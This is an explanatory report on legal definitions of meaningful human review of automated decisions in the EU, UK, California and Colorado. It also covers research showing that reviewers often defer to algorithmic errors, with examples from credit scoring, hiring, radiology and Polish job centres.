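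In the Polish system, reviewers took a risk only when they disagreed with the automated result. A bank could reduce this imbalance by asking employees for a short reason whether they confirm or change a score, so that those who confirm a wrong score must also account for it. Keeping no records would also address the imbalance, but courts and regulators need records to tell whether a review was real.

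The Dutch authority wants reviewers to be free to overrule an algorithm without being punished for an honest mistake, but it also wants the organisation to check the quality of their work. It acknowledges that monitoring can make people less willing to question the software, and advises organisations to take care over how they monitor reviewers and explain the monitoring to them. That leaves the employer with the hardest part, which is working out how to check reviewers' work without discouraging them from questioning the software.

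### Protection from reprisal in the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, explicitly protects human overseers from reprisals. It applies to companies that organise work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. Article 10 requires these companies to have enough staff to oversee the automated systems that monitor workers or make or support decisions about them. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority they need for this, including to override automated decisions. The company may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this work.

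This goes further than Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which requires authority and support but does not expressly prohibit reprisals. A manager at a delivery company who disciplines an overseer for reversing ten suspensions would breach the national rules that implement Article 10. A bank employee disciplined for similar reversals would have to rely on general employment law.

Daily targets are harder to challenge under Article 10. A manager who requires 60 decisions a day has not punished anyone for a particular override, even if the pace makes overrides rare. An overseer would probably have to argue that the company had not provided enough staff or had not given her real authority.

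Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The rule would make automatic suspensions like those behind the 2026 fine against Uber unlawful, even without proof that they significantly affected the driver. It is less clear how well the rule prevents hollow review. The competence and protection requirements apply to the people the company assigns to oversight and evaluation, and the article does not expressly include the person who closes an account. A platform might argue that this person needs no special training, but the reference to overriding automated decisions suggests that the legislators had individual cases in mind as well as general evaluations.

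Most EU countries have yet to put these rules into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four missed the deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December and that about half of the other 24 countries were debating theirs. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Szabová (2026) notes in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* that the Czech Republic published a draft act whose main provisions should apply from January 2027.

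The delay matters because a directive binds member states and normally gives an employee no direct claim against a private company. In the other 23 countries, an overseer at a private platform generally can't yet rely on Article 10 against an employer who punishes them for overriding automated decisions, unless national law already offers similar protection.

### Keeping responsibility with the organisation

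Competence rules can make reviewers scapegoats. Respondents to the Dutch consultation warned that organisations may shift responsibility to individual reviewers, although errors often result from wider choices about the system. They added that a reviewer's presence can make the system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account.

The authority accepts this point and places final responsibility with organisations. It advises them to involve reviewers in designing the process and to test the whole arrangement before using it. The test should establish how long a review takes, what reviewers don't know and which factors the algorithm leaves out. Respondents also wanted training for managers and a documented procedure for reviewers who doubt a result.

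The tax administration (Belastingdienst) fell far short of this. It told the authority that it used more than 100 selection tools, and that people intervened after selection in over three quarters of the cases. It reported that nobody intervened for nearly 15% of the tools, and that for a few it did not know whether anyone did. It had carried out a data protection impact assessment for fewer than one tool in ten. The authority did not accept the reported human involvement as meaningful, and told the administration to investigate it and submit a plan by 1 December 2025. The administration summarised the concern as human intervention that was not always meaningful, or that it could not yet demonstrate.

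### How concrete is the official advice?

The EDPS's 2025 paper discusses common but mistaken assumptions about human oversight, such as the belief that a person with formal authority will use it. It takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the means to intervene, access to relevant information, the freedom to override, and "fitting intentions", which means a commitment to reducing risks for the people affected. An overseer can have the necessary knowledge and power but lack the last condition. For example, an employee whose bonus depends on avoiding unpaid loans may be able to spot a wrongly low credit score but have little wish to look for one.

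The paper also recommends a presumption of automation where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it operated alone and design the oversight accordingly. A similar concern underlies the phrase "draws strongly" in SCHUFA, but the EDPS states that the paper offers no legal interpretation.

In May 2026 the EDPS turned the paper into a self-assessment list for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Its items are often more definite than the Dutch questions.

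| Subject | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, March 2025 | EDPS, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Do reviewers know its limits and how often it errs? | Mandatory training that covers possible failures |
| Time | How long do reviewers usually have? | A maximum workload for each shift, and no other tasks during oversight |
| Power to override | May reviewers override, and does a policy say so? | The task description states the power explicitly |
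| Fear of reprisal | Do reviewers suffer for disagreeing? | A formal power to halt the whole system without reprisal |
| A second person | Does the decision require a team? | More than one independent reviewer for high-impact decisions |

Neither document is a test of legal compliance, and the EDPS says so expressly about its checklist. Even a specific item on the checklist, such as setting a maximum workload, gives no figure, so an institution could choose 300 files a shift and still tick the box. To find a better figure, it could follow the Dutch authority's suggestion to go through the process several times with reviewers and measure how long they need. The bank could time its employees on files that include withdrawn bills and missing payments, and set a quota that gives them enough time to finish the difficult ones.

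## How do the United Kingdom and US states define meaningful human review?

The United Kingdom requires "meaningful" human involvement but hardly defines it, while California and Colorado list what a reviewer must know, do and have the power to change. Colorado also presumes that a score influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at the score before deciding, so the organisation must show that the review was independent. The main US rules start to apply in 2027 and have not yet been enforced.

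### The United Kingdom's one-word test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". EU data protection authorities had to infer a similar idea from the word "solely", but the UK legislation states it explicitly. A British bank therefore can't argue that any click by an employee counts as meaningful involvement, and the careless loan employee's refusals are solely automated.

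The Act doesn't explain what makes involvement meaningful, but it requires anyone assessing this to consider one factor, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so it's doubtful that a refusal that simply follows the score had meaningful human involvement. The careful employee relied on the applicant's car loan and disregarded the two mistaken bills, so profiling contributed much less to her refusal.

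The definition does not mention competence, training or authority. A bank could argue that an untrained employee is meaningfully involved if she reads every file attentively. The regulator could reply that she adds little if she can't interpret a score or has no power to depart from it. Both arguments are possible because the Act names only one consideration, profiling, "among other things".

The Secretary of State can reduce the uncertainty by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify cases that do or do not involve meaningful human involvement. For example, the regulations could exclude any refusal where the employee didn't open the file. They could also provide that approval by a certified credit officer always qualifies, even if the officer never opened the file.

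The Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The careless loan employee had that opportunity and didn't use it, so her refusals would not count as entirely automated under this test. Since Parliament wrote a different test for everyone else, based on meaningful involvement, a court would have good reason to require more from a bank than an employee's unused power to intervene.

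### What follows from a hollow review in the UK

The UK's new articles also now generally allow the solely automated decisions that the EU's Article 22 prohibits, if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

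A British bank whose employees confirm loan refusals without reading the files may therefore be acting lawfully, provided it treats the refusals as automated and offers the required safeguards. The more likely problem is that a bank treats them as human decisions. It would then have no reason to tell an applicant that software had in effect refused her loan, and she might never learn that she could ask for a person to intervene.

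The safeguard refers only to "human intervention", without the word "meaningful". Under the Act's parallel rules for law enforcement, a police force may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. A bank would have a weak argument if it used this difference to justify only a quick look when an applicant complains, because the applicant must also be able to contest the decision, and she can't really do that if the reviewer doesn't consider her objection.

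The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published updated draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described more fully what a reviewer needs. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the committee did not consider the "mere presence" of a human sufficient. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output.

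This standard is stricter than a requirement to read the file, because a loan employee who sees the score of 480 first may read the rest of the file looking for reasons to refuse.

Crick, chief scientific adviser to a UK government department but writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available. The committee's report recommends new legislation, including an AI bill and an independent statutory oversight body. The report does not change the law, and the government can decline to introduce the bill or the body.

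### California's privacy regulations

California's privacy agency has written a more specific definition. Its regulations apply from 1 January 2027 to technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, summarises the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

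- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Suppose a company uses software that scores job applications out of 100 for how well they match a vacancy. An experienced accountant receives 41 because the software doesn't recognise her foreign qualification. A recruiter who understands the score, reads her CV and can invite her to an interview meets all three conditions, even if he then rejects her. A colleague who rejects everyone below 60 without reading their CVs fails the second condition.

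Another recruiter might read every CV but believe that a score of 41 means a 41% chance of doing the job well. He would fail the first condition however long he spent on the file. California's regulations can therefore apply to a decision because the reviewer doesn't know what the score means, whereas the UK's definition leaves open whether that knowledge matters.

The required knowledge is still limited. A recruiter may know exactly what a match score measures without knowing that the software overlooks foreign qualifications. The condition about other relevant information might help, because the CV lists these qualifications, but the recruiter has to recognise their value without a warning from the software company.

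As under the GDPR, the rules do not apply if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. Otherwise, the business must tell people in advance how it uses the technology and what role a human plays, and must explain individual results on request. It must also let people opt out or appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. This last requirement has exceptions, including one for some hiring tools that only assess an applicant's ability to do the job and do not unlawfully discriminate. The rejected accountant might therefore have a right to an explanation but not to a human appeal.

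The regulations also cover only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A firm below all three thresholds could let software reject every applicant without coming under these rules.

### Evidence before dismissal: California's SB 947

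California took another approach to dismissals with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which became law on 30 September 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the bill prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and adds duties for employers that rely primarily on them. These rules start on 1 July 2027. They don't cover hiring, so they don't apply to the accountant's rejection.

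An employer that relies primarily on a system must have a human reviewer corroborate the system's output with other information. The California Legislature's June analysis of the bill lists supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's own work, peer reviews and witness interviews as examples. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it against the worker.

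An older dispute about Amazon shows what this could change. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a lawyer for Amazon wrote in 2018 that the company's system tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon later denied that the system dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override it. At one Baltimore warehouse with about 2,500 full-time workers, roughly 300 lost their jobs for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018.

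From July 2027, a Californian warehouse that used such a system would have to do more than give a supervisor the power to override it. If the software recommended dismissing a worker whose scanner had been idle for 50 minutes, the supervisor would have to look for other evidence, and might learn from a colleague that the conveyor belt had broken down. If the supervisor then concluded that the output was misleading, the employer could not rely on it. The supervisor's conclusion would therefore have more force than a recommendation to override the system.

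Corroborating a decision is still a narrower task than deciding the case afresh. A supervisor who looks only for support may stop after finding three earlier warnings in the personnel file, but these add no independent evidence if the same software issued them. SmarterArticles similarly objects that a reviewer may end up checking the machine against its own numbers. Interviewing the worker or inspecting the conveyor belt would be a better check.

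The word "primarily" also leaves room for dispute. An employer could argue that the software's recommendation was one factor among many, so the duty to corroborate didn't apply. To test that claim, the state would have to examine what else the supervisor considered, which is much the same evidence corroboration would have required.

After the decision, SB 947 requires the employer to tell the worker that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. The worker can ask for a description of the data used. An earlier version of the legislation would have required notice in advance, but the governor vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it required notice even for harmless tools. Penalties are up to $500 per violation, and only public authorities can enforce the act, so a worker who suspects that the corroboration was a formality can't sue under it.

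### Colorado's definition of meaningful human review

The Colorado General Assembly put a detailed definition in the statute itself, *Senate Bill 26-189*. The act, approved in May 2026, replaced a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. It covers decisions from 1 January 2027 about matters including jobs, loans, housing, education and public benefits. Like the EU's AI Act, it calls the organisation that uses the technology the deployer.

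The deployer must designate someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. That person must also:

- have training in how to conduct the review;
- consider relevant, available primary evidence;
- not default to the system's output; and
- have access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input and the main factors behind it.

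Under this definition, the loan employee should read the phone company's letter, because it is primary evidence about the two bills. She should also be able to find out how the software treats withdrawn bills, since that is a material limitation. Developers must disclose known limitations to deployers and, where relevant, supply instructions for human review, which addresses a gap in California's regulations.

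Colorado's ban on defaulting to the output applies to the reviewer's conduct, so a trained reviewer with full authority still fails to meet the definition if she approves whatever the software recommends. Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act instead concerns whom the organisation assigns. The Colorado act doesn't define "default", however, and frequent agreement with the software doesn't prove that a reviewer is defaulting to it.

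This kind of review is available only after an adverse decision that the technology materially influenced, such as a refused loan. The applicant has to request it, and the deployer must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can also ask the bank to correct wrong personal data, but this right does not cover predictions or scores. She could have the phone bill record corrected, but her score of 480 would remain until the bank recalculated it or reconsidered her application.

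In *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, Staney (2026) describes the rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 to implement the act. Deployers must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45 days. AI "may not assist" in the review, so a bank can't have a chatbot reread the file and an employee sign off on its answer.

Some of the cases that drew attention to human review in Europe might fall outside the Colorado act. The act covers work only where an employer-employee relationship exists or may exist, and many ride-hailing drivers have no such relationship. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. Colorado drivers in the same position as those who sued Uber in Amsterdam could face both obstacles.

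### Colorado's presumption of influence

The act applies only if the technology "materially influences" a decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. If a recruiter rejects the accountant after seeing a match score of 41, an outsider can hardly tell whether the score affected the decision.

The adopted rules deal with this problem by presuming material influence. According to Staney, the presumption applies if the system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. So it applies if the recruiter saw the 41 while deciding, even if he didn't follow the score or admit to having considered it.

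The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. The evidence can show that this person:

- carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is the act's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology);
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review; and
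- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer's decision was inconsistent with the output can also help. An employer that hired the accountant despite her score of 41 could cite the hiring as evidence. If it rejected her, it would have to rely on the recruiter's work, such as interview notes and comments on her qualifications.

The rules give a hiring example in which a manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the first person on a ranked list without considering anything else, the employer has no such evidence.

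In an August draft, Colorado officials proposed two alternative standards, which differed mainly in how hard it would be to rebut the presumption (Byte Back, 2026). According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the draft applied the presumption only if the output also matched the outcome. Under the adopted text, seeing the output is enough to trigger it. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, reported that the draft also accepted as rebuttal evidence a judgement recorded before the decision-maker saw the output.

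A prior judgement is unusually good evidence because the score can't have influenced it. The adopted rules rely on less direct evidence. A recruiter might interview the accountant for an hour, review her work and still reject her because the 41 made him doubt his good impression. He would have done substantial independent work, but the score would have changed the outcome. The rules accept evidence of a serious review in place of proof that the score made no difference, and this is probably the best evidence an outsider can get in most cases.

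Businesses objected that the presumption reaches too far. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the October draft should follow the statutory standard more closely. This objection has some basis because the act requires an effect on the outcome, while the presumption is based on someone having seen the output. But the act expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions about material influence, and a deployer can rebut this one.

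If the deployer rebuts the presumption, the act's duties on notices, correction and human review don't apply to that decision. The presumption therefore serves much the same purpose as the GDPR's threshold, but Colorado's act specifies who must produce the evidence, which the Amsterdam courts had to work out in the Uber case. Other laws govern whether the employer discriminated against the accountant.

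### Enforcement in Colorado

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's requirements, and a violation counts as a deceptive trade practice. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a deployer 60 days to cure a violation if a cure seems possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A bank that had given an applicant an inadequate review could presumably cure the violation by having someone review her case properly. This would help other applicants only if the bank also changed how its employees review cases.

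For at least three years, deployers must keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The act lists software versions and change logs as examples, but not reviewers' notes. A deployer that wants to rebut the presumption will need some record of the review anyway.

The enforcement date is uncertain. Staney reports that the rules are adopted but not yet final, and that a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Crenshaw adds that the attorney general's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust, but objects that this promise doesn't bind the office. A company with sincere but poorly documented reviews may face little risk of enforcement at first.

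### The definitions compared

The careful loan employee and the careful recruiter would probably satisfy every definition that applies to them, as long as they have the required training and their employers keep evidence of their work. Their careless colleagues would not satisfy any of the definitions. The definitions differ most for reviewers who work hard but lack knowledge, time or power. In the table, "the state" under "Who must prove it" reflects the ordinary rule that an authority alleging a violation must prove it.

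| Rule | What triggers it | What the reviewer must know | What power the reviewer needs | Who must prove it | Effect of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Not specified | Not specified | No special rule, but the organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance | The decision is solely automated; safeguards apply, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
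| California's privacy regulations | A covered business uses an output for a significant decision | How to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | Ordinarily the state | Notice, access to information and, with exceptions, an opt-out or human appeal |
| California's SB 947 | An employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | Other information that supports or contradicts the output | To reject the output | Ordinarily the state, but the employer must have corroboration | The employer may not use the output; penalties of up to $500 per violation |
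| Colorado, during the decision | The deployer sees a score, rank, classification or recommendation | The subject, and substantial information besides the output | To conduct an independent review | The deployer, to rebut the presumption | The act's duties on notices, correction and human review apply |
| Colorado, after an adverse outcome | The person requests a review | How to conduct the review, with access to the output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors | To approve, modify or override the decision | Ordinarily the state, but the deployer must keep records | A deceptive trade practice, usually after 60 days to cure it |

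## Do competent and trained reviewers catch a system's errors?

Competent reviewers catch some of a system's errors and miss many others. In experiments, experienced professionals usually resist wrong advice better than beginners. But in one experiment, very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms for which they had received a wrong suggestion. There is less evidence that training or explanations help. Some reviewers also see a problem but let the output stand. In Polish job centres, staff who were critical of an algorithm hardly ever overruled it.

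### Green's case against oversight rules

Much of the current debate starts from *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), which reviews 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of the evidence contradicts them.

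The research shows that reviewers both trust systems too much and override them when they shouldn't. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Judges in several US jurisdictions overrode their risk assessment software, often to detain defendants it had recommended for release. They were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In laboratory studies, people struggled to tell good predictions from bad ones, and their corrections tended to make the results worse.

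Green sees a structural reason for this. An organisation usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge the algorithm's predictions, which can be harder than making their own.

This argument is most convincing when the reviewer and the software have the same information. A loan employee who finds the phone company's letter has information the software lacks, and she can see that the two withdrawn bills shouldn't count without being a better forecaster. Green doubts that people can reliably combine such facts with a score, because they pay more attention to whatever the score measures. In simulated court decisions, judges, law students and laypeople gave more weight to risk when they saw risk scores. But Green also cites a counterexample from Allegheny County in the United States, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode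 many of an algorithm's errors.

The review covers training in less detail. Green relies on publications from 1999 and 2010 for the claim that training reduces some aspects of automation bias without eliminating it, and lists reviewer training among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

### Three ways a review can fail

A loan employee may not notice that the two phone bills are mistaken. She may notice but still confirm the refusal because she doubts her own judgement or fears her manager. Or she may override a correct score, for example by approving a loan for a likeable applicant who can't repay it. These three failures have different causes, so a measure that prevents one may not prevent the others.

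Psychologists often divide the errors instead into commission errors, where someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. People can make commission errors because they don't notice the conflicting evidence or because they defer to the system despite it. Most experiments record only the final answer, so they can't distinguish these causes. An experiment can separate them better if participants answer alone before they see the advice, because someone who then gives up a correct answer has at least noticed the disagreement.

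### Hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers in two fields where the AI Act regulates automated decisions as high-risk. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany. These "applicants" added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers used the results to build AI systems that predicted an applicant's performance. The "generic" systems, which used gender and nationality among other data, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems left out both characteristics.

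In the main part of the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair system and a third from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that the system took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

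The professionals followed the discriminatory systems as readily as the fair ones, but they didn't follow either kind closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote in a summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

The advice still changed the overall result. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with a fair system showed no gender preference, and those with a generic system favoured men. Reviewers can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias.

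The experiment's evidence on warnings is less clear, because every group that used a generic system was told about its bias. The warning may have reduced the system's influence by an amount that nobody measured. The bias also didn't count as a mistake in the game. The generic systems predicted performance with just over 91% accuracy, against about 85% for the fair ones, although the researchers had no separate data on which to test them. Most participants would have earned more by following either kind of system than by making their own choices, so a professional who resisted the discriminatory advice on principle could expect to earn less.

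Interviews with 13 of the participants support this reading. The interviewees put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation and said they lacked feedback on whether decisions were correct. These professionals knew about the system's flaw but had no clear instruction to act on it.

In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices reflected the bias in the advice, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

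### Job-centre staff in Poland

In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study how advisers in Polish job centres oversaw, in their daily work, the algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories. The advisers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it.

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, gives the override rate. In early ministry figures, advisers had changed the category in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of advisers had done so at least once. The share of cases changed remained below 4% in later figures. Changing a category exposed an adviser to the ministry's scrutiny and required a typed justification, which took time.

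Advisers also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per adviser. That December, the interview that produced the category lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or roughly 20 seconds per required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. A rushed adviser might miss a wrong category, but the advisers' critical attitudes suggest that many noticed problems and deferred anyway. ITA's *Human in the Loop* (2025), a notice for a seminar by Sztandar-Sztanderska, describes the staff as over-relying on the algorithm. That term can suggest trust, which these advisers seem to have lacked.

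The override rate also leaves out some of the advisers' influence, because they could affect a person's category through the answers they entered. The questionnaire didn't list homelessness as an obstacle to finding work, so an adviser might enter "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third category whatever the score. This didn't necessarily help, since people in that category could get hardly any support.

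The Polish research can't show how many errors the advisers missed. The algorithm did not estimate people's real chances of finding work, so there were no correct answers to compare its categories with. It is better evidence about deference. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies four types of factors that shape this kind of oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A rule about reviewers' competence mainly affects professionalism.

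### Does professional experience help?

Medical experiments can measure errors more directly, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

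| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the system's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the right rating, but they still missed over half of the errors.

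*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller study, also found less automation bias among reviewers with more training. It gave 20 trainee radiologists risk estimates from a language model, and the odds of automation bias at the higher of two training levels were about a tenth of those at the lower level. The true difference could be much smaller because the sample was so small, and the trainees read descriptions of images instead of the images themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often.

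Pathologists did considerably better in a randomised trial of an AI model for diagnosing lung disease. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 12 of those 120 readings (10%), the pathologist adopted the wrong prediction and became less accurate as a result. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they might have misjudged some of those cases without the model. Overall, the model improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them. The trial comes from the paper that presents the model, so independent researchers would need to repeat it, but it shows that experts can work with an accurate system without adopting many of its mistakes.

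### Does training help?

A radiologist takes years to gain experience, whereas a bank may train its reviewers in an afternoon. That training can cover how the software works, where it fails and how automation bias arises. The experiments on medical experience don't test whether learning these things improves a review.

Training matters most obviously when people don't know how to intervene. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated control system sometimes pushed the plane's nose down unexpectedly. It says pilots struggled to override the system in emergencies, partly because Boeing had told them too little about it and their training was inadequate. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Pilots in a diving plane know something is wrong, while a loan employee looking at a plausible but mistaken score has no such signal. Instructions for overriding the score won't help her until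 she suspects a problem.

Knowing a system's weak points could help a reviewer decide where to look. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about focusing on borderline grades or using what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find undeserved points. The workshops gathered the views of a few small groups, so they can't show that a targeted search catches more errors.

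Practice alone may not teach people when to distrust a system. In an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after the algorithm was explained to them and they had used it for several rounds. The researchers argue that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight.

Warnings about automation bias may also address only part of the problem. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and others, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate however it was labelled. A course that teaches loan employees to be wary of computers might therefore leave them just as ready to accept a wrong recommendation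 from a colleague, or from software they don't think of as AI.

### Explanations can make errors more convincing

An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake if she has something to check it against. If the bank's screen listed the unpaid bills that lowered a score, for example, an employee could compare them with the letters in the file.

Many explanations don't allow such a check. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and one in which the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. In another study, people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its errors. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

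Language models can support their answers with citations, which look like the evidence a careful reviewer would want. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study of 46 physicians who answered medical questions alone and then with a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a cited source seemed to support the model's answer, the rate at which physicians adopted correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but the rate at which they resisted wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%.

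The comparison wasn't randomized, because the physicians themselves rated whether a source supported the answer. A physician who already found an answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Even so, a reviewer who looks up a source and finds that it seems to agree may still approve an error, despite having done more than the careless loan employee.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more often when its output is harder to verify independently. This suggests that employees are especially likely to accept a purchased credit score that comes without its inputs, however well they understand lending.

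### Judging before seeing the output, and judging in a hurry

Asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve the joint result, according to experiments that Green cites. The reviewer then has her own view to compare with the output. The evidence from medicine is less clear about the best order. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared physicians who received the AI's opinion first with those who received it second. Both groups made better diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources.

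Reviewers who answer a question before seeing a system's advice can still abandon a correct answer afterwards. The 46 physicians all answered alone before they saw the model's advice, yet they often switched to wrong answers that seemed to be backed by a source. An early draft of Colorado's rules accepted a prior judgement as evidence, and the physicians would have had that evidence even for questions on which they abandoned the right answer after seeing the model's advice.

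Reviewers often complain of time pressure, but it has received relatively little attention. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how it affects the use of AI advice in pathology. The researchers found the clearest form of automation bias, errors that people would have been unlikely to make without the system, in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these errors significantly more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe, because participants in a hurry moved closer to the system's wrong output. The researchers caution that there may have been too few errors to reveal an effect on frequency.

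### Which failures do competence rules address?

Competence rules are best suited to the first failure, in which the reviewer doesn't notice an error. Knowledge of the subject helps reviewers recognise an implausible output, as the very experienced radiologists sometimes did, and knowledge of the system's weak points may help them decide where to look. But reviewers also need information that reveals the error, such as the phone company's letter.

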